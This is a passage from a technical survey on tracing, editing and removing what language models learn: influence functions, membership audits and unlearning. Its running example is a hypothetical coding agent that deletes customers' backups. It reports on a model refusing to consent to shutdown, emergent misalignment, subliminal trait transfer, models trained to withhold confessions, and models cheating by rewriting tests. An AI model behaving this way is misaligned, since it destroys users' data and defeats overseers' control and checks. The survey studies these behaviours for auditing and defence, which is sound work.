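The two-key memory used earlier shows how protecting keys limits edits. If the only protected key is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the null space consists of multiples of (0.8, −0.6). The key k₁ = (1, 0) points partly in that direction, so an engineer can still change its answer. Protecting (0.8, −0.6) as well leaves no free direction, so AlphaEdit cannot make the edit. In real layers, the method treats directions that the sampled keys hardly use as completely free. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and it applies only to the sampled knowledge. A model that uses its full capacity will also have fewer such directions.

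Suresh and Hariharan's (2026) *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* confirmed the method's main results. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.3 per cent of the edited statements and 93.4 per cent of the rewordings. AlphaEdit did much better than ROME and MEMIT, which collapsed in Yang and colleagues' sequential tests, but its test was easier because it only compared two probabilities. The score for neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent, so the method's guarantee leaves many of those facts unprotected.

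After 5,000 edits, success on the edited statements was between 48 and 49 per cent in all four models tested, about what chance would produce. GPT-J had recovered to 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or caused by a fault in the evaluation. After 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had also become worse at refusing unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones.

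The method also failed on Gemma2-2B, where only 45.3 per cent of edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra step in this model that rescales the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the running total. AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added directly. Edited models sometimes wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores were good, and the researchers could not rule out a bug in the original software as the cause.

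AlphaEdit improves on earlier methods without locating facts any more accurately. It edits the same layers and differs only in how it changes the weights in them. Nishi and colleagues report that distortion also increased with the distance of the edit when they used other methods, including AlphaEdit.

### A fair comparison of edit sites

Researchers choose where to edit by tracing, by gradients, by which layer works best on average or, as in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), by which layer responds most strongly to the fact. They usually combine each choice with a different editing method, so it is hard to tell whether the site or the method produced the result. A few comparisons hold the method constant. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used MEMIT to make the same 1,000 edits in eight ranges of layers in Gemma-2-2B.

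*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in a version of Gemma3 that also processes images. Editing the layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a demanding test of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for editing the last three layers. On the corresponding test of leaving other knowledge unchanged, the traced layers scored 17.4 and the last three scored 19.8. The better choice therefore depends on how much weight an engineer gives to each test.

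To settle whether locating a fact helps, an experiment would have to use the same facts and the same editing method throughout, and allow each edit to change the same number of weights by the same total amount. It could then compare four sites:

- the layer where tracing peaks for the fact, averaged over several wordings;
- one fixed layer that worked best on a separate set of facts;
- the layer where tracing peaks for some other fact, chosen at random;
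- a random layer.

The models would write free-form answers. The experimenters would score them on the edited fact, its rewordings, its implied consequences, closely related facts that should stay the same, and unrelated abilities. They would test after one edit and again after thousands. If editing at a fact's own tracing peak worked better than editing at the fixed layer, especially on implied and related facts, finding the fact would have helped predict what the edit does. If editing at another fact's peak worked just as well, tracing would have provided information about the model's layers in general but nothing useful about that fact.

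## Can a behaviour be traced to the experience that taught it?

The company would want to know which sessions taught the coding agent its habit, because even if an engineer could edit the habit out of the weights, next month's fine-tuning might teach it again. Attribution means tracing a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. The methods described so far help little. Extraction can recover a session without showing that it affected the model, an adapter that describes a weight change may identify a habit but not its source, and researchers have tested trained-in identifiers only on single facts. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate each example's effect, to search the training text for matching passages, and to test whether training used a given example.

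### Influence functions

To find out how a training session affected a model's behaviour, we could retrain the model without that session and compare its behaviour with the original's. Doing this for thousands of sessions would take thousands of training runs. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, instead use the finished model to estimate how it would behave if a session had been left out.

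Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, z, an extra weight ε in that average. Setting ε to −1/N removes the example, and setting it to 1/N adds a second copy. The best weights shift slightly, and calculus gives the rate of the shift at ε = 0:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. To get from weights to behaviour, an auditor chooses a number f that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a command that deletes a backup. With g_f as the gradient of f,

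influence of z on f = −g_fᵀH⁻¹g_z.

The score is large if training on z moves the weights in a direction that also changes the behaviour. The inverse Hessian reduces movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving far along them would worsen the fit to the other examples.

We can check the estimate on a model with a single weight θ. Its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on each number z is (θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 3. The second derivative of the loss is 2, and the gradient for the example 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, so the rate of shift is 6/2 = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/4, which gives an estimated change of −0.75. The true change is −1, because the average of the other three numbers is 2.

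With more data, the estimate for one example improves. If the training set has 100 copies of each number, the estimated change in θ from removing one 6 is −0.00750, and the true change is −0.00752. But the estimates for all 100 sixes still add up to −0.75, while removing them all changes θ by −1. Influence scores can be accurate for each example and still be wrong for a group. This matters for the coding agent because its habit probably came from several similar sessions.

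### Why the Hessian needs approximating

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best setting of the weights. Developers usually stop training earlier, and many settings may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems by replacing H with G + λI. Here G is a simplified Hessian with no negative curvature and λ is a small positive number, so an inverse always exists. The score then estimates what would happen if training gave z some extra weight while penalising any departure from the model's current outputs and weights. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this modified target,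 but did not test how well the target matches real training.

An approximation called EK-FAC made the calculation feasible. It treats each layer separately and assumes the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the error derivatives at its output. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so the part for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. Under the independence assumption, two matrices of roughly 4,096 × 4,096 can approximate it, one computed from the inputs and one from the error derivatives. EK-FAC then uses sampled gradients to correct the approximation's curvature in each direction.

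Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, far larger than in earlier work. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages. A passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query.

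These results suggested that larger models generalise more abstractly, but Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text, studied models before fine-tuning, and included only the feed-forward layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out the attention layers of a small model lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

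### Testing the scores by retraining

The natural way to test an influence score is to change the training data and retrain. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes two common versions of this test for GPT-2. In one, researchers train 100 models, each on a different half of the data, and compare their losses with the losses predicted from the scores. In the other, they remove the 50 to 300 passages with the highest scores, retrain, and compare the result with the result of removing the same number at random.

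Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which training sentences should score highest. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on data that included the sentences containing it and another on data with those sentences removed. If only the model trained with the sentences got a test question right, the sentences had evidently made the difference. The researchers then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences were among those removed.

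To focus the scores on the pattern itself, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring training sentences belonged to the removed set under the best of three approximations. The share was at most 51 per cent for two other patterns, 35 per cent for facts and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

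Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the target. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Ranking single mentions highly may not be an error, since they may help a model guess the right answer. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both things, and without many that mentioned one, it lost only 261 of them. Some of the other facts may have survived because the filter missed alternative names, but a fact can evidently have more sources than a short list can contain.

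*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) validated influence scores for grammar by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, but it warns that this test does not show that the scores predict how large a removal's effect will be. The scores may also miss redundancy, where removing one sentence changes nothing because others teach the same thing.

Even a good score applies only to the version of the model it came from. As *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains, the gradients and the Hessian depend on the current weights, so scores from two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) are not comparable. If a session scores higher in the coding agent's June version than in its May version, the auditor cannot conclude that the session has become more important.

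### Searching the training text

A search index is much faster and needs no gradients. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built one for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and processes an answer of about 450 tokens in 4.5 seconds on average. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest match at each place.
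2. Keep the matches least likely to occur by chance. The software multiplies together the overall frequencies of a match's tokens, which favours long matches with rare words, and keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match.
4. Merge matches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many keywords they share with the whole conversation, giving rare words more weight.

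The index is fast because it stores the training text as a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. For the text "the agent deleted the backup", the list is:

- agent deleted the backup
- backup
- deleted the backup
- the agent deleted the backup
- the backup

To look up "the backup was gone", the software finds where the phrase would fall in the alphabetical list, which is at the end. The longest match must be next to that position, and here the neighbouring entry shares "the backup". The software therefore needs only one search per starting position and doesn't have to scan the text.

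Such a match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues say users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. In one of their examples, a model solves a competition problem, and its calculation of a binomial coefficient appears word for word in the training data. The model may have learned the step from the matching document, but it may also have learned the general method from thousands of other calculations. Matching can also miss a cause that shares no wording with the output, as with the passage about the ship's computer.

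An auditor of the coding agent could still use an index to find every session in which the agent ran a particular deletion command. This would show how common the command was and which sessions might have taught the habit, but it would not distinguish the sessions that did from those in which the agent was already following it.

### Testing whether training used an example

Data owners often want to know only whether a developer trained on their documents. Membership tests look for signs that a text was in the training data. A basic test measures perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and tends to be lower on text the model has trained on. But perplexity is also low on simple or common text, so the tester needs to compare the result with the model's perplexity on similar text it has not seen.

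Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, built this comparison into a test with known error rates. The auditor does not need the weights, but does need:

- the probability the model gives to each token of a submitted text (some of their measures use the probabilities of all possible next tokens);
- some documents known to have been in or out of the training data, to learn how to combine several measures of familiarity;
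- further documents known to be unused and otherwise similar to the suspects;
- for fine-tuning, the same access to the model as it was before.

They divide each document into passages and calculate a p-value for each one, roughly the share of unused passages that look at least as familiar. They then score the document by averaging cot(πp) over its passages, where p is each passage's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 gives 31.8 and a p-value of 0.5 gives zero, so one highly familiar passage can raise the score of a long document. Finally, they compare the document's score with those of unused documents. If one of 99 unused documents scores at least as high, the document's p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02.

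The table gives their main results. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The last column shows how many training documents the test finds when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the unused ones.

| Documents | Model | AUC | Found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers used in the original training | Pythia-6.9B | 75.5% | 15.6% |
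| Synthetic articles used in fine-tuning | Pythia-2.8B | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers used in fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 97.0% | 53.5% |

It is easier to show that a developer used a collection than to identify which items it used. When half of a collection of 100 papers came from the training data, the test almost always detected a difference from unused papers. But when Niu and colleagues tried to list the individual papers used, with at most 10 per cent false entries on average, the list included fewer than a tenth of them.

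The error rates hold only if the unused documents resemble the suspected training documents in every respect except whether the model was trained on them. When Niu and colleagues included too many long answers among the unused medical records, the share of false entries exceeded 10 per cent in one setting. A publisher who compared old articles with new ones could likewise mistake a change of topic or style for evidence of training.

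### Membership in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks which ones succeeded. Ordinary membership tests work poorly here because the model isn't trained to reproduce a fixed text. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called DIBA that looks for changes in behaviour instead.

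The auditor samples several answers to each problem from the model before and after this training, then measures how much the success rate changed and how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to the words in the new model's answers. A classifier combines these measures. The auditor therefore needs the trained weights, the earlier checkpoint (or something very close to it) and a program that can check answers. In the main experiments, the auditor also has similar problems and knows whether each was used in training.

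On mathematics problems, DIBA's AUC ranged from 0.713 to 0.835 across two model sizes and two training algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. No existing method tested exceeded 0.645. With false alarms limited to 0.1 per cent of unused problems, DIBA found 7 to 15 per cent of the practised ones. An auditor without similar labelled problems has to train the classifier on other public data, and the results are less reliable if the training algorithm was different.

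How detectable a problem is depends on what the model learned from it:

| Type of problem | AUC |
|---|---|
| Solved every time before and after training | 0.485–0.551 |
| Never solved before or after | 0.528–0.687 |
| All others | 0.765–0.937 |

The training rule, GRPO, explains most of this. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the average, so training makes none of them more or less likely. The model then learns almost nothing from the problem, even though it was in the training data. A model can also improve on problems it never practised. Most of DIBA's false alarms were easy problems of this kind, which the model had become better at by practising others.

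The company that runs the coding agent already has its training records, so these tests would mainly help outsiders, such as a customer who had refused permission to use its sessions. After running them, the company still wouldn't know which of the sessions it used had caused the habit.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on code with hidden faults could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other groups have since produced this "emergent misalignment" with bad medical advice and other narrow datasets, while harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect. This complicates attribution because no training example contains the behaviour that the auditor wants to explain.

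In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores could identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, asked it 44 questions ten times each, and had another model score the answers for harmfulness. They repeated the training 12 times for each way of filtering the data.

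| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| A random 20% removed | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence removed | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence removed | almost 55% |

The scores were informative. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Yet removing the most influential fifth eliminated only about a ninth of the misaligned answers, and a random 5 per cent of the data, or 295 examples, produced as much misalignment as the full set. No single example is therefore necessary, even though together they cause the behaviour, so an auditor who removed examples one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered.

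The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measure influence on a general trait, such as "evil", rather than on particular answers. They find a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait and use the activation along that direction as f. On four datasets in which half the examples were harmless, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait, and the method did better than ordinary influence functions. A cruder method, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of 1,161 seconds and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. For the coding agent, an auditor could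 look for a direction that represents carelessness with other people's files, although nobody has shown that such a direction exists.

Later explanations of emergent misalignment also point to something the examples have in common. Researchers found that strengthening or weakening features associated with an "evil" persona made models more or less misaligned. Training may therefore make bad advice more likely by strengthening a persona the model already had, and that persona then affects other answers. Another group reproduced the behaviour with a single rank-one adapter, the smallest possible kind. Betley and colleagues found that faulty code did not have this effect when the prompt explained that the code was for educational purposes, so what a model learns from the same code can depend on the context that comes with it.

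In such a case, an auditor can still find out whether a dataset caused the change and estimate which examples contributed more than others. It makes little sense to look for the one example that taught the model to be harmful, because almost any few hundred of the examples would have had the same effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder still to trace, because the training examples appear unrelated to the behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

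Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 10,000 number sequences for each dataset and discarded any output that contained other text. The effect depended on the rank of the adapter. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

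The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. It was then fine-tuned, using a rank-32 adapter, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Afterwards, it mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent with an empty one. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else restored little.

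Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for how the numbers carry the preference. One is that raising the probability of some tokens unavoidably raises that of unrelated ones, so number tokens may be tied to animal names. Other researchers traced the effect to the tokens where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions, and found that it vanished when training ignored those tokens. Nief and colleagues suggest that a low-rank adapter reproduces the teacher's choice of digits by reproducing its preference for the animal, and that the familiar system prompt triggers this preference.

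The title of their paper is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the effect in those models also depends on a low-rank adapter.

Neither reading the numbers nor searching them for "wolf" would reveal the preference. A membership test could at best confirm that training used them. An auditor can still establish which dataset caused the preference by training models with and without that dataset, and can use records of which model wrote the data, and under what instructions, to decide where to look. The coding agent is in a similar position to the student because it trains on sessions that an earlier version of itself produced. An auditor who finds nothing about deleting backups in those sessions cannot yet rule them out as the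 source of the habit, and should test the agent with the system prompt that the company used in training.

### Retraining without the accused examples

Whichever method is used to identify the training data behind a behaviour, researchers have to check the result by retraining the model without the suspected data and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. This is impractical for the original training of a large model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports that its 270 runs on models with 67 million weights would have been too expensive at a larger scale. Retraining is realistic for fine-tuning, where Paulo and colleagues ran every comparison 12 times.

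For the coding agent, the company would start from the checkpoint it had before last month's fine-tuning and train several versions on:

- all of last month's sessions;
- the same sessions without the accused ones;
- the same sessions without an equal number chosen at random;
- the accused sessions alone.

The company would then put each version in simulated environments with a full disk and count how often it deletes a backup. It would need to repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because the deletion rate could vary by chance. It can run this test only if it has kept the checkpoint, the exact data and the training settings.

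If removing the suspected sessions eliminates the habit but the random removal does not, those sessions were necessary for it. If training on them alone produces the habit, they were sufficient. Paulo and colleagues' results show why both tests matter: a small part of the bad advice was enough to cause misalignment, but removing a fifth of it made little difference. So a habit that remains after the suspected sessions are removed may still have come from them, because other sessions could teach it too. The company would then need to remove larger groups, such as every session in which the agent deleted anything. If the habit remains even when the company skips last month's fine-tuning, it must have come from an earlier month or from the original model.

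## Does failure to recall show that the experience is gone?

Retraining from an old checkpoint is expensive, so the company might instead train the coding agent to stop deleting backups and to stop mentioning the customer whose data it lost. If the agent then passes every test, the experience may be gone from the weights, or it may still be stored there and the tests failed to elicit it.

### Four explanations of silence

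When a model fails to produce an item, there are four possible explanations:

- Training never stored it. The item may not have been in the data, or the model may have kept too little of it.
- Later training overwrote it, much as learning a second pair damaged the first in the two-key memory.
- The weights hold it, but nobody has supplied the right cue. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography yet fail a simple question about the same person.
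- The weights hold it, but further training has taught the model to withhold it, as with the AuditBench models trained not to confess.

An auditor with access to earlier checkpoints, and permission to train copies of the model, could expect these results:

| Explanation | Same cue, earlier checkpoints | New cues, current model | Training on related items only | Relearning the item itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
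| Never learned | Fails | Fail | Does not bring it back | As slow as for a new item |
| Overwritten | Works | Fail | Does not bring it back | Slow, or faster if traces remain |
| Not cued | Fails | One may work | May bring it back | Fast |
| Withheld | Works before the withholding began | One may work | Often brings it back | Fast |

Recalling an item in response to a cue shows that the model has stored it, provided the same cue fails on a model that never saw the item. Failure to recall is weaker evidence, because a better cue might still work. The methods in the last two columns are therefore useful, because they can reveal stored material without anyone having to find the right prompt.

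### The relearning test

Unlearning methods usually try to make a model answer badly on one topic and normally on everything else. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the other answer been true. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, this means

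I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the weights helps in guessing the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test:

1. Collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Train the resulting model on T.
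4. Test it on V.

Training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. If the model can recall those facts again after this training, its weights still held them, and the training undid a general tendency to suppress them.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten while lowering it on other text, RMU disrupts the model's activations on the topic, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. Their measure was

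recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of major events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because some correct answers come from guessing. If the original model scored 60 per cent and guessing would score 25 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 52.8 per cent. That is 79 per cent of the way from the guessing score to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

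Results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35 per cent after the other two methods. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after training on T, so the low rates may reflect little more than guessing. The coding agent also acquired its habit through fine-tuning, which might make the habit easier to remove, but the birthdays are only one dataset of simple facts.

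Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model with deliberately hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, and training on T brought accuracy on V back to 83 per cent. But failure to recover V would not prove that the facts had been removed. If a separate mechanism hid each fact, training on T would not recover the facts in V.

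The test also works better for facts than for skills, because practising part of a skill can teach the rest. An auditor of the coding agent could avoid this problem by testing arbitrary details of the suspected sessions, such as which customer used which disk. If those details came back, that would show the weights still hold something from the sessions, though not necessarily the habit.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that ordinary unlearning is no more robust than safety fine-tuning, and that both mostly obscure knowledge. Newer methods are more robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step that targets the minor components of a model's internal representations, and reports less recovery on the Years facts and on two sets of questions about hazardous knowledge.

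### Two models with the same answers

A model can retain what it learned even after it is trained to match the outputs of a model that never learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's word probabilities on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

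A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The formerly bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from its old weights, although its answers gave almost no sign of it. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, showed the same pattern. An auditor would learn very little from questioning such models about which of them had once known the material.

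This result also suggests a way to remove knowledge. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a network with random starting weights to reproduce that model's outputs. This second step is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new network kept most of the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned model did, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

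Distilling into a completely new network costs a lot of computing time. Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages the old weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network starts from scratch. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more computation to repair the network. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

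The evidence from a larger model is weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on the MMLU test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model was originally trained on.

Distilling the coding agent into a new network could discard whatever the agent's outputs no longer show, but the new network would learn to copy any habit still present in the outputs used for distillation.

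### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Developers can also plan for removal before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, often of ones and zeros, so that training examples on a chosen topic update only a chosen region of the weights. Deleting that region should then remove the model's knowledge of the topic. The locality assumption is doubtful for ordinary models, but this training is designed to make it true for the chosen topic.

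In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only these parts. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

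The researchers then trained the model on biology again and counted the steps it needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. It took 350 steps, the same as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had undergone RMU took only 50. The method used on the first model slowed its learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent.

The method also tolerated missing labels. A smaller experiment tried to remove Spanish when a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent as many. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also tends to change those weights most. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were tiny by current standards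 and that they measured how well the models predicted text, not dangerous abilities.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion weights. With a module deleted, a model performed much like one trained without that module's topic, even after a small, fixed amount of relearning. The researchers expect more relearning to recover some of the ability, even in models that never saw the data. They did not test how later instruction training affects the separation of topics.

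Partial competence in a topic is poor evidence that a model studied it. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without one category used general knowledge from the other stories to predict stories in that category as well as an ordinary model did 65 per cent of the way through its training.

Most existing models have no reserved weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move hazardous knowledge into separate weights after training has spread it through the model. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers copy the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, while general text is processed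 without them. The researchers then delete the copies and apply a little RMU to the remaining weights, which still hold some of the knowledge.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary text, accuracy rose to 42.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent for RMU alone. However, the procedure puts the removable experts back during this fine-tuning and takes them out again afterwards, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens if someone fine-tunes the model without them.

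*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to behaviour. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training changes only one set, which the researchers delete after training. In one task, an 8-billion-weight model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Before the deletion, up to 38 per cent of its attempts replaced the test with one that always passes. Afterwards, the model rarely cheated by any method.

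A second version of GRAFT trains on recorded coding sessions, some of which contain cheating, so it is closer to the company's monthly fine-tuning. A 32-billion-weight model trained this way never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and solved as many tasks as one trained on perfectly filtered sessions. The company could flag sessions with suspicious deletions and confine them in the same way. But it would have to do this during training, so GRAFT would not remove the agent's existing habit.

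### Savings

A person who has forgotten a language may still learn it faster the second time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this effect in the 1880s by relearning lists of nonsense syllables. The time saved, called savings, can reveal a memory too weak for recall:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for a comparable learner that never knew the item)

The two-key memory shows the effect. After learning both pairs in turn, it returns (0.64, 0.6) for k₁ instead of (1, 0), an error of length 0.70. A matrix that started at zero and learned only the second pair returns (0, 0.6), an error of 1.17. If each training step on the first pair halves the error, the matrix that learned both pairs needs three steps to get below 0.1 and the other needs four, a savings of 25 per cent.

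In *SoftModel*, Xie (2026) reports a much larger effect in networks that keep learning while in use. The networks learned one artificial task, then switched to another and lost accuracy on the first. When the first task returned, they regained their earlier accuracy in 2 to 3 batches of data, while a fresh model needed 20 to 29. Xie calculates that relearning was 7 to 10 times faster, a saving of roughly 86 to 90 per cent.

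The report comes from a single independent researcher, who used small networks, synthetic data and three random seeds, so its results are weak evidence of how much large language models would save. The returning networks had also practised the second task, which may have taught them something useful for the first. Comparing them with a network trained only on the second task would separate this benefit from memory of the first.

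Deeb and Roger object to using relearning time as a test because it usually lacks a reliable baseline. If an agent relearns a habit in 40 steps, an auditor cannot tell whether that is fast without comparing it to a similar agent that never had the habit. Some training methods are also designed to slow relearning. Lee and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues had suitable baselines because they trained models without the material, but few auditors of a large model could afford to do that. Even reliable evidence of faster relearning would show only that something remained in the weights, not what the agent had done or for which customer.

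### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that, before any tests, an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coding agent still has its habit. Each test detects the habit 60 per cent of the time if it is there, and never reports one that isn't. Let p be the starting probability and m the chance that every test so far would miss a habit that was present. After only clean results, the probability that the habit remains is

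pm / (pm + 1 − p).

After one clean test, m = 0.4 and the probability is 0.2/0.7, or 28.6 per cent. If the tests are independent, a second clean test lowers m to 0.4² = 0.16 and the probability to 13.8 per cent.

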